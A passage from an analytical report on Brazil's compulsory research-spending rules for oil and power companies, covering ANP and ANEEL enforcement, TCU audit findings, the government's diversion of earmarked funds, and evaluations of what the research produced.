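Companies can also meet part of the duty by paying into an approved programme. One is ANP's scholarship scheme, which has used money from the clause since 2019 and spent R$48m in 2025. Others support start-ups and train suppliers. ANP treats that part of the duty as met when the company pays, so it works like a levy. For the start-up and supplier programmes, a company's yearly payments may not exceed the larger of 10% of its previous year's obligation and a sum set in ANP's manual.

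### Shortfalls

Companies have from January of the year the obligation covers until the following June to spend the money. ANP sometimes moves the deadline. For the 2022 obligation, it gave companies until 15 August 2023, partly because business did not get close to its pre-pandemic level until the second half of 2022, according to the law firm BMA.

If a company with a concession or a production-sharing contract hasn't spent the full amount by the deadline, ANP adds interest at the Selic benchmark rate to the unspent balance and carries it into the next year. Suppose the owner of the example field spends R$100m of its R$138m. With the Selic at 12%, the missing R$38m becomes R$43m, and next year's obligation is R$181m if output and prices stay the same. ANP also adds rejected costs back to the balance, with interest.

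ANP takes the minimum shares into account when it calculates the balance. If the owner of an early concession spends the full R$138m but gives universities only R$50m, it should still have R$19m left to spend.

This interest is as weak a deterrent for oil companies as it is for power companies, and ANP's resolution lacks ANEEL's two-year ceiling on balances. The resolution's general sanction for breaking the rules is that ANP may refuse to recognise the spending. A fine would have to come from the oil contract or from other legislation.

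Petrobras faces a harsher rule under the transfer-of-rights contract. If it doesn't spend the research money on time, it must pay the unspent amount to the Treasury plus 30%, or plus only interest if ANP accepts that the cause was outside the company's control. This gives Petrobras a strong reason to spend on time, but not necessarily to spend well. If it is in a hurry, it may fund whatever projects the universities have ready.

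Companies that spend more on research than required receive a credit, which earns interest at the Selic rate. Research spending in the five years before a contract first generates an obligation also counts toward it, so a company developing a new field can start long projects early.

### What the auditors found

ANP's series shows what companies owed, not what they spent or what ANP accepted. ANP concedes that it has a large backlog of accounts to check and that it inspects projects long after they take place. Until it clears the backlog, the accepted total for recent years will remain uncertain.

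ANP's internal auditors concluded in 2016 that the agency was not inspecting research spending satisfactorily. They called for objective criteria for judging results and indicators to measure them. A second internal audit, which finished in 2023, found that ANP had not carried out these recommendations and that the problem had worsened. ANP lacked a proper computer system, so managers could not get the information they needed to build indicators.

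TCU later examined the research programmes in oil, gas and mining. It concluded that ANP's programme lacked medium- and long-term objectives, targets and indicators, and that the way ANP inspected projects discouraged real innovation. It also found that Brazilian suppliers did little of the research compared with the other recipients, although developing national industry is a stated purpose of the programme. ANP's note repeats these conclusions but leaves out the court's figures, including the suppliers' share.

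The finding about suppliers is a fair judgment of the programme, but ANP's inspectors are not the main cause. The early concessions set no minimum for suppliers, and companies free to choose had their own laboratories to fund. In a separate audit of "local content", the policy that makes producers buy a share of their equipment and services in Brazil, TCU (2026) found too little coordination with the research policy, which is meant to strengthen the same suppliers.

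In its *Relatório Anual de Tecnologia e Meio Ambiente* for 2023, ANP set out to consolidate and evaluate what the money had achieved. The auditors object that, without agreed criteria, ANP has no consistent way to compare projects.

Resolution 918, which came into force in April 2023, did not deal with any of this. It replaced ANP (2015), a technical regulation that the agency had amended in 2016, 2019 and 2022. BMA describes it as a consolidation that created no new obligations. ANP put a proper revision on its agenda for 2025–26 and spent two months in 2025 collecting opinions. ANP (2025), a follow-up note signed in February 2026, reports 257 suggestions from 29 respondents. The respondents described the checks as slow, complicated and too focused on individual expenses, and said that ANP had too few staff for the work.

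Some of these respondents stood to gain from lighter inspection, since the agency had invited every oil company with an obligation to reply. But the internal auditors and TCU, which had nothing to gain from it, had already reached much the same view. Replacing the receipts is harder because, although they are a poor guide to whether research was any good, they make it difficult for a company to pass off its ordinary running costs as research. An inspector who looks only at results would need some other way to catch that, and judging results takes more expertise than checking invoices.

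In August 2025, Moura listed new inspection strategies among ANP's plans. In December the agency issued the fourteenth version of its *Manual Orientativo* (2025), which gives guidance on the existing rules. When officials signed the follow-up note in February 2026, ANP still had to draft the new resolution, put it out to public consultation and hold a hearing.

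## What did Brazil's government do with the money it could reach?

The Brazilian state receives 60% of what power companies owe for research, through the national science fund (FNDCT) and the energy ministry. Between 2011 and 2019 the government spent very little of this money on electricity research. The companies controlled the other 40%, but in 2020 the government began moving the part they had not committed to projects into the Energy Development Account (CDE), which pays for electricity subsidies. Oil royalties earmarked for research also pass through the science fund, and the government withheld much of that money too.

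### The energy ministry's share

The law reserves the ministry's money for studies of how the energy system should expand and for surveys of hydroelectric sites. According to TCU, the ministry received R$2.451bn between 2011 and 2019 and spent R$55m of it, or 2.3%, on electricity research. The other 97.7% added to the federal government's financial surplus, the money it collects but does not spend, which it can use to pay interest and repay debt. The ministry did nearly all of its research spending in 2011 and 2012. Over the next seven years it spent about R$4m out of R$1.59bn, with nothing spent in 2013, 2018 and 2019.

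The obvious recipient was EPE, the state company that plans the energy system. The ministry told the auditors that at least part of the money should have gone to EPE. None went there directly, because companies pay into the Treasury's single account, which also funds EPE's budget. The 2.3% figure therefore slightly understates the spending, since the Treasury did pay for some planning, though not much. The government's budget bill for 2021 gave EPE R$37.4m, less than a third of what it had asked for, while the Treasury had received R$249m for the ministry in 2019. EPE warned that the cut endangered its ten-year expansion plan and its work on power auctions, which the law requires it to do.

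### The science fund's electricity account

FNDCT keeps the electricity money in a sector account called CT-Energ. The table shows where the money went, in rounded millions of reais, according to figures that the science ministry and the funding agency Finep gave the auditors.

| Year | Electricity research | Financial surplus | Other FNDCT programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 39 | 152 | 99 |
| 2012 | 31 | 175 | 139 |
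| 2013 | 13 | 103 | 262 |
| 2014 | 10 | 70 | 512 |
| 2015 | 5 | 313 | 163 |
| 2016 | 6 | 84 | 303 |
| 2017 | 2 | 199 | 267 |
| 2018 | 87 | 264 | 233 |
| 2019 | 2 | 312 | 206 |
| Sum of the rows | 195 | 1,672 | 2,184 |
| Subtotal printed in the audit | 108 | 1,533 | 2,184 |

The auditors concluded that 2.8% of the money went to electricity research, but the rows of their table give 4.8%. The printed research subtotal is lower than the sum of its rows by almost exactly the 2018 entry, R$86.7m, which is far out of line with the years on either side. Either the auditors left 2018 out of their sum or the entry is wrong. The subtotal would fit if the correct figure were R$86.7 thousand and had been copied into a column of millions. The surplus column also has an error of R$139m, which the 2018 entry does not explain.

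The conclusion holds on either reading, because at least 95% of the money went elsewhere. The auditors' claim that less than 3% of the state's whole share reached electricity research depends on the lower figure. With the rows as printed, the ministry and CT-Energ together spent about 3.8% of that share.

More than half of the CT-Energ money went to other FNDCT programmes. It may still have paid for good science, so it is not lost to research as the surplus is. However, electricity customers were paying for research in other fields without being told.

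### From the electricity bill to the surplus

A company works out what it owes, then pays FNDCT by bank slip and the energy ministry through a federal payment form. The money is then federal revenue, and a ministry can spend it only if the annual budget law authorises the spending. The government can instead propose to put the money in the contingency reserve, a budget line where it stays unspent, and Congress approves this with the rest of the budget. At the end of the year the cash is still in the Treasury and counts towards the surplus. The same happens when the government authorises a programme but never carries it out, and some of the ministry's surplus arose this way.

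The auditors blamed the low priority given to research, worsening public finances and the cap on federal spending that Congress wrote into the constitution in 2016. Under a cap, earmarked revenue is worth much less to the ministry that receives it. Suppose the government collects 100 for research and is already spending as much as the cap allows. If it spends the 100 on research, it has to cut 100 elsewhere, even though the money has its own source. If it leaves the 100 in reserve, the deficit falls by 100 and only research programmes suffer.

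But the cap cannot be the main cause, because it first applied to the 2017 budget and the ministry had already almost stopped spending in 2013.

Unlike the energy ministry's money, CT-Energ's could also be moved out of electricity research. Congress had required FNDCT to keep a separate category for that research, but later laws allowed the money to be used outside it. Law 10,197 of 2001 allows part of it to go to a fund for research infrastructure, and Law 11,540 of 2007 lets FNDCT spend on "transversal" actions, which draw on several sector accounts at once.

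### Why the auditors did not call it illegal

The auditors wrote that this looked illegal at first sight, since the law states what the money is for. They did not propose that the court forbid it, because other federal funds were in the same position and the court had already dealt with several of them.

In 2016 the court warned the government that using a special fund's money for another purpose broke the public finance law of 1964 and the Fiscal Responsibility Law. A year later it considered the telecommunications funds. The largest had collected R$85.4bn since 1997 to pay for inspecting telecoms services, but less than 5% had been spent on that. The auditors found a legal basis for every use they could identify. They wanted to limit the Treasury to the sums that Anatel, the telecoms regulator, listed in its plans. Bruno Dantas, the minister in charge of the case, refused because this would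 have given Anatel the final say over part of the federal budget.

The court considered FNDCT itself in 2019. The fund had collected over R$4bn in 2017, but the budget had allocated about R$2.6bn to it and the government had released only R$900m. The audit team wanted to recommend changing it from an accounting fund to a financial one, to make it harder for the government to use its money for other things. Minister Ana Arraes thought this would be unworkable during a severe fiscal crisis and would intrude on the government's discretion.

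According to the auditors, these rulings allow the government to divert the money, even to debt repayment, because the choice belongs to the officials who manage public finances and to Congress when it passes the budget. So in practice an earmark restricts what a ministry may spend the money on, but does not oblige the government to spend it.

This is a defensible view of the separation of powers, but it leaves electricity customers with a poor deal. The auditors pointed out that the money comes from customers' bills, so using it to repay debt turns a charge for a service into a regressive kind of tax.

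The government's supporters responded that old earmarks tied governments to outdated priorities. A proposed constitutional amendment based on this argument would have abolished about 248 public funds and released R$219bn for repaying debt. The auditors replied that most of those funds dated from before the 1988 constitution, whereas the electricity system needed new technology more than ever. The argument for flexibility would also be more convincing if the government had offered to cut the charge. In the telecoms case, the court ordered a study of whether the charges were too high for what the funds were spending, but in the electricity case the auditors proposed only to inform Congress and consider a separate audit of the sector funds.

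### Oil royalties and CT-Petro

CT-Petro, the science fund's oil account, got its money from royalties. Oil producers in Brazil normally pay a royalty of 10% of the value of their output, and the petroleum law of 1997 gave the science ministry a quarter of the portion above 5%. At the full rate this is 1.25% of the value of the oil. A field that sells R$13.8bn of oil a year would provide about R$172m for CT-Petro, compared with R$138m under the 1% research clause in the field's contract.

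Royalty money went through the same budget process, and the government also held back much of it. Congress then reduced this source of money. Law 12,351 of 2010 created a Social Fund, mainly for education, health and other social spending, and gave it the central government's share of royalties from pre-salt concessions. The pre-salt later supplied most of the growth in Brazil's oil output. A 2012 law changed the division of royalties again, but the Supreme Court suspended much of that law in 2013 in a dispute between the states.

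The oil account kept its legal purpose but lost its claim to money from the best fields. Congress could not do the same to the research clause because it is part of the companies' contracts. Colombia's government has also spent royalties meant for science on other things.

### The ban on withholding

Scientific societies and universities campaigned for years against the withholding, and Congress responded with Complementary Law 177 of January 2021. It bans the government from putting FNDCT's revenue in the contingency reserve or limiting the fund's spending during the year, unless revenue falls short. It also made FNDCT a financial fund, as the audit team had wanted in 2019. The government had based the withholding partly on article 9 of the Fiscal Responsibility Law, so the new law amended that article.

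The president signed the law but vetoed the ban on the reserve, and Congress overrode the veto in March 2021. The 2021 budget, which Congress passed the same month, still had much of the fund's money in reserve. In August 2022 the government tried again with Provisional Measure 1,136, which took effect at once but would lapse unless Congress approved it within a few months. It capped the fund's spending at 58% of its revenue in 2023, rising by ten points a year to 88% in 2026, and allowed full spending only from 2027. Congress never voted on it, and it lapsed in February 2023. The ban then applied again, so the government could no longer hold back 22% of the money in 2025 and 12% in 2026.

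The ban solves only part of the electricity problem. It covers only FNDCT, so it does not protect the 20% that companies pay to the energy ministry. It also does not stop FNDCT from spending CT-Energ money on other fields of science, which was the largest single use of that money between 2011 and 2019. Finep may also lend up to half of FNDCT's budget to companies. Loans hurt the government's fiscal targets less than grants do, because borrowers repay them, but they are of little use to a university laboratory.

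TCU's figures stop in 2019, before the ban. They cannot show whether more money has reached electricity research since then.

### The Treasury's interest in the research rate

A government that keeps most of the money from a research levy has a reason to want a higher levy. In 2022 Congress passed a bill that would have kept distributors' rates at 0.50% for research and 0.50% for energy efficiency. The president vetoed the equal split. O Setor Elétrico (2023), a trade magazine, quotes his objection that it would postpone federal revenue and could harm the fiscal targets. The quoted passage does not mention what the research might achieve.

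Because of the veto, the long-postponed rates of 0.75% for research and 0.25% for efficiency took effect in January 2023 and lasted until Congress restored the equal split in January 2025. For a distributor with net operating revenue of R$10bn, the change raised the payments to FNDCT and the energy ministry from R$30m a year to R$45m. The magazine, whose readers include companies that depend on the efficiency programme, correctly complained that the programme had lost half its funding.

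Congress had already used the same law to raise money for other purposes. From 2010 to 2012 distributors had to pay the Treasury an extra 0.30% of net operating revenue, according to the version of the law published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress. The money compensated states and municipalities that lost tax revenue on generator fuel when remote areas joined the national grid. The distributor in the example paid R$30m a year for this, more than the R$20m it controlled for its own research.

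### Taking the companies' unspent money

By the end of 2019 the power companies had built up R$3.1bn in unspent research balances, because they spent little in the early years and the balances then earned interest. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, ANEEL suggested moving part of this money to the CDE to hold down electricity bills. The government did so on 1 September with Provisional Measure 998, which Congress turned into Law 14,120 in March 2021.

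The CDE pays for discounts to poor households, connections in remote areas, fuel for power plants off the national grid, and subsidies for coal, wind and solar power. Customers provide most of its income through quotas in their bills. These quotas have traditionally covered whatever the account's other income did not (ANEEL, 2026). Moving research money into the CDE therefore reduced what customers had to pay, without increasing the subsidies.

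ANEEL's Resolution 929 of March 2021 set out the transfer and divided the money in two:

- The backlog was money from before September 2020 that companies had not committed to a project, whether by signing a contract or by ordering work to start. ANEEL put it at R$1.75bn for research and efficiency together, payable in nine monthly instalments from April to December 2021.
- The current stream was part of the money falling due between September 2020 and December 2025. ANEEL expected it to yield R$2.14bn, including R$480m in 2021. Each company's percentage depended on how much of its money it had already committed.

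Together these come to R$3.89bn, of which R$2.23bn was due in 2021. That was about 9% of the CDE's R$23.9bn revenue that year, as listed in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Conta de Desenvolvimento Energético (CDE)*. The forecast for the remaining four years averages R$415m a year, or roughly 1% of the account's revenue.

ANEEL could not tell the auditors how much of the R$3.1bn in research balances companies had already committed, but the R$1.75bn allows a rough estimate. If the uncommitted backlog was R$1.75bn even with the efficiency money included, companies had probably committed or spent at least R$1.3bn of the research balance by then. The comparison is rough because the dates are eight months apart, but a good part of the unspent balance was apparently committed to projects under way.

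### What article 5-B requires

Congress put the transfer into a new article, 5-B, of the electricity research law. Under the main clause, money that companies have not committed to projects goes to the CDE between 1 September 2020 and 31 December 2025. The first paragraph reserves at least 70% of the total available for the research and efficiency programmes, so no more than 30% can go to the CDE.

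The audit twice reverses the split, describing the law as sending at least 70% of the uncommitted money to the CDE, although it also quotes the article in full. ANEEL slides from June 2023 confirm that 30% goes to the CDE and 70% to projects in both programmes. The mistake matters because the law as written cuts the research budget by up to a third, while the audit's version would eliminate most of it.

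The second paragraph covers the older backlog but does not repeat the 70% floor. It also sends the CDE the money from projects that ANEEL rejects and from projects that companies cannot prove they carried out. Previously, a company could spend a disallowed sum on another project. Under article 5-B, it must pay the same amount to the CDE instead.

The table shows, in millions of reais, what the full 30% would mean for the distributor with revenue of R$10bn, which owes R$100m a year for research and efficiency.

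| Destination | September 2020 to 2022 | 2023 and 2024 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own research projects | 14 | 21 | 20 |
| Its own efficiency programmes | 28 | 14 | 40 |
| CDE | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| FNDCT | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Energy ministry | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Procel, the national electricity-saving programme | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In the first period, a distributor that owed R$100m could have controlled as little as R$14m of research, or 0.14% of its revenue. The rates changed again in January 2025, so that year's split was close to the one in the first column.

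### Was the transfer justified?

One argument for the transfer is that customers had already paid the money, which companies were holding in their own accounts, where it produced no research. Many households lost income in the pandemic, and the electricity sector had taken out large emergency loans that customers would repay through their bills. TCU's auditors listed lower defaults and the use of idle money as benefits. The transfer was also fairer than what happened to the state's share, since it returned the money to people who pay electricity bills.

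These arguments are good for a single transfer of the backlog but much weaker for five years of deductions from new money. The relief to customers after 2021 was about 1% of the CDE's revenue, while the companies' programmes lost up to 30% of their funds. The transfer also outlasted the emergency. The government used the proceeds of privatising Eletrobras, the big power company, to pay off the emergency loans early (ANEEL, 2025). The loans had disappeared from the CDE's accounts by the end of 2024, but companies had to keep sending research money for another year.

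The transfer also treated companies unequally, in a way that a regulator would not want. It took money that companies had not committed by 1 September 2020, the date of the provisional measure itself. That cutoff sensibly prevented companies from rushing to sign contracts in response, but it ignored why the money was uncommitted. Nearly half of the balance at the end of 2019 was still within the time allowed. A company that had been saving for a large project, as the rules permitted, lost its money on the same terms as one that had ignored the obligation for years.

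The transfer was not a bad outcome for a company in default. The company had to give up cash it had been using as cheap finance, but it no longer had to find a research project, manage it and wait years to learn whether ANEEL would accept it. A company with a serious research department lost more, because it had plans for the money.

The percentage on new money rewarded companies for signing contracts early. This could reduce the backlog, but it also gave them a reason to commit to whatever project was ready, since money held back for a better one might go to the CDE. Companies probably concluded that saving is risky, because a government that has taken uncommitted balances once can do it again. That could discourage large projects, which need several years of funding.

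### Collection, and what followed

ANEEL's 2021 forecast of R$3.89bn is the best guide to the scale of the transfers, but the actual total depended on companies' revenue and how much they committed to projects, both of which changed over the five years.

Companies seem to have paid most of what they were asked for. CCEE, the electricity trading chamber, manages the CDE and collected the money. According to CCEE's *Relatório dos Auditores Independentes*, an audit of the account by Ernst & Young, companies still owed the CDE R$16.2m for research and R$13.2m for efficiency at the end of 2024. The total is less than one average month of the forecast transfers. By contrast, about a fifth of what companies had declared they owed the energy ministry in 2016–2019 did not appear in the Treasury's records. The comparison is not exact, but a public list of what each company owes and a single body to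 collect it probably improved collection.

In its June 2025 note on the CDE budget, ANEEL also expected companies to return R$77.9m that year, in a single payment, after inspections of their research and efficiency programmes. This is small next to the backlog but more than the R$29m that the auditors had recorded as owed to the account a few months earlier.

The transfer of new money ended on 31 December 2025. Congress had amended the research law five weeks earlier to make new wind and solar projects pay, but it did not change the end date. The paragraph on rejected projects has no end date of its own, so ANEEL may still be able to send money from those projects to the CDE. Assessments used to take so long that ANEEL could be judging older projects for some time.

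The CDE is still under pressure. Its 2026 budget is R$52.66bn, 7% more than in 2025, according to TNOnline's *Aneel confirma orçamento da CDE de 2026 em R$ 52,66 bilhões*. From 2027, a law passed in November 2025 will limit what the account can raise from its main sources, including the quotas in customers' bills. Subsidy recipients will have to cover any excess through smaller benefits. The law also added a general category of CDE income, "other resources" intended to keep bills low, that does not count toward the limit. The law does not mention research money, and moving any to the CDE would need a new legal basis. But the companies and consumers who stand to lose subsidies now have a reason to look for this kind of income.

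## Did the required spending in Brazil produce useful research?

Brazil's power companies spent R$5.25bn on their own research projects between 2011 and 2019. The projects produced thousands of papers and trained many researchers, but evaluators have repeatedly concluded that few projects led to new products or changed how the industry works. It is much less clear how much of the research companies would have done without the requirement. For the oil clause, ANP's figures mostly cover money and projects rather than results.

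### Three evaluations

In 2011 Ipea, the federal government's economic research institute, published *Inovação tecnológica no setor elétrico brasileiro*, an evaluation of the electricity programme from 2000 to 2007. It consists of four papers written in partnership with ANEEL. Ipea classed 61% of projects as incremental innovations, meaning small improvements to existing products or methods, and many others as not innovations at all. It also stressed the breadth of the research network that the programme had created, according to *Enquadramento analítico para uma avaliação do programa de P&D da Aneel* (Castro, Podcameni and colleagues, 2017).

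The 61% is not a bad result in itself. The programme was meant to solve companies' technical problems and so eventually lower customers' bills, and a cheaper way to inspect power lines does that without being a breakthrough. The projects that were not innovations are more worrying.

The second evaluation is *Sugestões de aprimoramento ao modelo de fomento à PD&I do Setor Elétrico* (2015) by CGEE, a policy studies centre supervised by the science ministry. The ministry asked for the study, the British Embassy and UNESCO paid for it, and ANEEL took part. The study combines official spending data with interviews and workshops. It names seven interviewees and about fifty workshop participants, so it mainly reports what experienced people thought was going wrong.

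They disagreed about the causes. Companies complained about ANEEL's scoring criteria and said the inspectors were too numerous and did not understand research. Academics disliked the audits. All the groups, especially the officials, said the programme was poorly coordinated with other research policies. CGEE concluded that companies concentrated their spending on development and that this work was very far from actual innovation within them.

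CGEE did find an encouraging increase in the size of projects, which it took as a sign that the programme was maturing. In 2007, 84% of projects cost less than R$1m. By 2012 most cost more than that, and 5% cost between R$25m and R$61m. CGEE also expected companies to begin spending more than the minimum, because they had held money back while they worked out ANEEL's new rules of 2008. According to TCU's figures, they did so in 2012 and 2014 but not from 2015 to 2017.

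The largest evaluation covers 2008–2015, the first eight years after ANEEL stopped assessing most projects in advance. GESEL carried it out with RedeSist, another research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Thirty researchers held more than 110 interviews with power companies, suppliers, universities, public bodies, funders and consumer groups. They also mapped which institutions worked together on projects.

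Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues (*Programa de P&D da ANEEL*, 2020) report complaints from these interviews that companies passed over the more innovative projects, had trouble absorbing what universities produced and did not always trust the universities. Interviewees also said that universities and companies worked to different timetables. Other complaints concerned bureaucracy, the registration of patents and software, ANEEL's final assessment, and the difficulty of turning a prototype into a commercial product.

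The GESEL study was itself a project under the programme. Five electricity groups (EDP, CPFL, Energisa, AES and Enel) backed it with money from their research obligation, which their customers pay for. ANEEL, whose rules the researchers were judging, had the final say on whether the study's cost counted towards that obligation, and one of ANEEL's directors wrote the book's preface.

The study is better evidence that the projects produced little innovation than that ANEEL's assessments were to blame. Neither the sponsors nor the regulator gained from a finding of weak results, but the sponsors stood to gain if the regulator was blamed for them.

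The evaluations are also not fully independent of one another. Nivalde de Castro, the head of GESEL, attended CGEE's workshops with two colleagues from his university, and TCU later listed the GESEL book among the criteria for its audit. TCU and GESEL both concluded that fear of disallowance could discourage investment, but TCU's conclusion rested partly on GESEL's work.

### Outputs and costs

Elisa Bastos Silva, the ANEEL director who wrote the book's preface, says the programme produced about 4,800 papers and more than 300 patents and other intellectual property registrations, and trained more than 1,500 people at postgraduate level. She puts average spending at R$580m a year, which matches TCU's figures for 2011–2019.

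She does not give the period for these totals. If they came from the 946 projects that companies completed between 2008 and 2020, at an average cost of R$1.23m, the total cost was about R$1.16bn. The projects would have produced an average of about five papers each, and about one patent or registration for every three projects. Dividing everything companies spent in 2011–2019 by the same totals gives a much higher cost per output, partly because that spending includes unfinished projects.

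| Output | Total | Cost each, completed projects (R$1.16bn) | Cost each, all spending 2011–2019 (R$5.25bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,800 | R$240,000 | R$1.1m |
| Patents and registrations | 300 | R$3.9m | R$17.5m |
| People trained | 1,500 | R$780,000 | R$3.5m |

These are not true unit costs, because one project can produce all three outputs and also a working device or a cheaper maintenance routine. The range also reflects uncertainty about total spending. Castro, Podcameni and colleagues put project spending in 2008–2015 at R$5bn, while TCU's yearly figures total only R$2.35bn for 2011–2015. For both to be right, companies would have had to spend almost R$900m a year in 2008–2010, when CGEE found them spending well below the minimum. The R$5bn may include money budgeted but not yet spent.

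The counts are also a poor measure of quality. Silva's paper total includes conference papers as well as journal articles, and her 300 registrations include other property rights as well as patents. A utility could publish five papers that nobody uses, or publish nothing about a new method that cuts its costs. ANEEL's scoring rewarded academic performance, so companies had a reason to produce papers whether or not the work needed them.

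The training figure is probably the best evidence of lasting value, because an engineer can use a master's degree in a later job even if the project that paid for it failed. But some of these people would have found another scholarship, so the required spending didn't cause all of the training.

### Would companies have done the research anyway?

One way to judge the research is by its effect on the companies' performance. Santos, Santos and Parente (2023), in *Inovação por pesquisa e desenvolvimento e medidas de desempenho empresarial*, studied 45 electricity companies listed on the Brazilian stock exchange, using 124 yearly observations from 2018 to 2020. After allowing for the companies' age, size and debt, they found no significant relationship between reported research spending as a share of revenue and return on assets, operating cash flow or profit margin. They also cite an earlier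 study of 2002–2009, which found no relationship between research spending and electricity companies' market value.

There are three problems with reading this as proof that the research was useless:

- The estimates are very imprecise. Those for return on assets imply that an extra 1% of revenue spent on research could go with anything from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of about 3.9. The average return was only 4.1%, so the study could have missed a very large effect.
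- The spending figures probably measure the obligation, not the research. The median company reported 0.74% of revenue, but distributors control only 0.2% for their own research and generators 0.4%. The rest must be mostly money that companies hand over to the state or spend on energy efficiency.
- Profit is a poor measure of benefit in this industry, because a distributor's savings eventually go to its customers. Three years is also a short time for research to pay off.

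Silva (2017), in *Análise do Programa de P&D regulado pela ANEEL*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília, compared research spending with patent applications and papers on electricity between 2001 and 2016. She concluded that the research obligation had contributed proportionally more to papers than to patents. But her totals cover the whole field, including manufacturers and universities that may not have taken part in the programme. The same objection applies to any correlation between the regulated spending and the sector's patents or customer satisfaction, which Munhz, Akkari and Santos set out to test.

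The programme's effect is hard to measure because almost every large utility came under the duty, which leaves few companies to compare them with. The exempt wind and solar generators are a poor control group because they have no network to run and mostly buy standard equipment. In slides on its later work, GESEL (2022) compared how often companies and suppliers carried out innovative activities inside and outside the programme. This comparison shows whether companies innovate without the regulator's money, but not what they would do without the duty. A company might move its best ideas into the programme because customers pay for the work there.

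The law allows better comparisons. Generators without a research clause in their contracts began paying only in 2006, so a researcher could compare them with other generators before and after that date. But the groups may have differed in other ways, and the early records are probably thin. The 2023 change in distributors' research rate is less useful because it affected all distributors at once, while the government was also taking some of their research money for electricity subsidies.

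Companies' voluntary spending in other countries gives a very rough idea of how much of the required research was additional. The distributor with revenue of R$10bn spends R$20m, or 0.2%, on its own research. British networks spent about 0.1% of turnover in 2001–03, before Ofgem introduced its allowance. At that rate, the Brazilian distributor would have spent R$10m anyway, so half of its required research would be additional. At the 0.3% that American utilities spent in 1994, none would be additional. The British figure is probably the better guide, because American utilities could still recover research costs from customers under the old system and were cutting their budgets quickly.

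If half of the company's R$20m goes to research it would not otherwise have done, this distributor's customers pay R$50m a year for research and get R$10m of extra research from the company, plus whatever the state funds with its R$30m.

### Why so few projects led to products

GESEL's explanation starts with companies' fear that ANEEL will reject their research spending. Suppose a company can choose between two R$1m projects, a safe one with a 5% chance of rejection and an ambitious one with a 30% chance. If ANEEL rejects a project, the company must spend another R$1m at its owners' expense, so the expected loss is R$50,000 for the safe project and R$300,000 for the ambitious one. If the ambitious project succeeds, most of the gain goes to customers or to the manufacturer that sells the product, so a careful manager would choose the safe one.

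Cerqueira (2019), in *A visão de inovação e a metodologia de avaliação subjacentes ao Programa*, an undergraduate monograph that Castro supervised, argues that companies afraid of having their spending disallowed produce software, papers and patents, which are easy to count but do not always matter much to the industry. The fear is reasonable, since ANEEL had disallowed some spending in 14 of the 60 files that TCU sampled. However, the argument relies heavily on what companies say about their own motives, and their dislike of having spending rejected may bias what they say.

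The GESEL researchers also blame what they call a linear view of innovation. ANEEL's manual requires each project to belong to one stage in a chain: directed basic research, applied research, experimental development, a prototype or pilot, and finally a first production batch or entry to the market. The researchers argue that innovation depends more on companies, universities and suppliers exchanging ideas throughout the process. They also argue that the programme neglects new services and better ways of organising a company because it was designed for new technology.

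The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the manual already let companies do much of what GESEL wanted. It allowed joint projects with universities, consultants and manufacturers, and encouraged companies to include a partner interested in selling the result. Companies could also charge market studies, patent fees, technology transfer and legal advice to the programme. But they had little reason to bring products to market, because distributors earn their income from running a network, not from selling equipment, and must share what they earn from inventions with their customers.

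Small projects made this worse. A budget below R$1m might pay for a researcher and a prototype, but probably not for the testing and certification that a manufacturer needs before it can sell a device to many utilities.

Poor circulation of results is harder to excuse, since distributors in different regions are not rivals. A useful method that isn't shared may help only one company's customers, although other distributors could have used it at almost no extra cost. CGEE proposed a shared knowledge base where companies could look up the findings of other projects, along with training courses and a revision of ANEEL's manual.

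### Strategic calls

The strategic calls that TCU praised make the duty a little more like a levy, because companies lose control over the research topic, although they still choose their partners and run the projects. In return, companies get early reassurance that the work counts as research, which should reduce their fear that the spending will be disallowed.

The 2011 solar call is the easiest to assess, because spending briefly rose well above the minimum the next year. The call may also explain some of the large projects that CGEE found in 2012 and attributed to the programme's growing maturity.

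Higher spending doesn't show whether the industry learned anything from the solar projects. Solar power later grew fast in Brazil, but it also grew in many other countries as panels became cheaper, so the call does not deserve much credit for that. Ipea's study ends in 2007, CGEE's project data in 2012 and GESEL's in 2015, all before the more recent calls, on storage and electric vehicles, could produce results.

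The newer projects are also much larger. The five hydrogen projects that ANEEL approved in 2025 will cost an average of about R$39m, roughly thirty times as much as the average completed project. Large projects are more likely to produce something a supplier can use, but when one fails, customers lose much more money.

ANEEL has also replaced the four criteria it used to judge ordinary projects with 17 indicators, which include strategic themes (GESEL, 2023). Castro wrote at the time that ANEEL's attempts to create a culture of innovation had so far produced unsatisfactory results. The new indicators may reduce the old bias towards papers, but companies could learn to target them as they did the four criteria.

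### The oil clause

In the oil programme, the 758 projects that companies submitted in 2024 had an average planned budget of about R$18m, about fifteen times the cost of an average completed electricity project. According to Moura, 117 of them were for experimental development and 70 were for laboratories and other infrastructure. Only 81, or about one in nine of all the projects, were for prototypes or pilot plants, which are close to usable products.

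These are all descriptions of what companies planned to do. Moura presented them for ANP's technology department in August 2025, 27 years after ANP wrote its first research clause. The challenges Moura listed for the industry included assessing the projects' social, economic and environmental impact and showing how close each technology was to being ready for use. This fits the internal auditors' complaint that the agency lacked criteria for judging results.

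The share reserved for universities, at least half under the early concessions, is the spending least likely to have happened without the clause. Petrobras needs laboratories to work in deep water, so it would probably have spent much of its own share anyway. It would have funded some university research too, but few companies would choose to send half of their research budget to outside institutions.

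Petrobras began a dedicated deep-water research programme in 1986, twelve years before the clause existed, so the clause did not create its deep-water expertise. It may have helped the company and its university partners go further, especially in the pre-salt fields. Suppliers are unlikely to have gained much, at least under the older contracts, because TCU found that they did little of the research.

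The clause's effect is hard to isolate because Petrobras owes about two-thirds of the money, so there is no large group of similar Brazilian producers without the duty. The obligation jumped between 2020 and 2022, mainly because oil prices rose. If research spending rose with it, that would be only weak evidence that the clause works, because higher prices also gave oil companies more cash, and they might have spent some of it on research anyway. A better test would compare Petrobras's total research spending with that of deep-water producers elsewhere, which had the same prices without a similar duty.

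## Can such a rule be imposed on oil projects already under way?

Oil companies in Brazil agreed to spend a percentage of their revenue on research when they signed their contracts. In Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, the offshore regulator imposed a similar requirement in 2004 on two projects that were already producing oil. Canadian courts upheld the rule, but an international tribunal found that it broke the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada had to compensate two American oil companies, though the regulator continued to enforce the rule.

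### What the owners had promised

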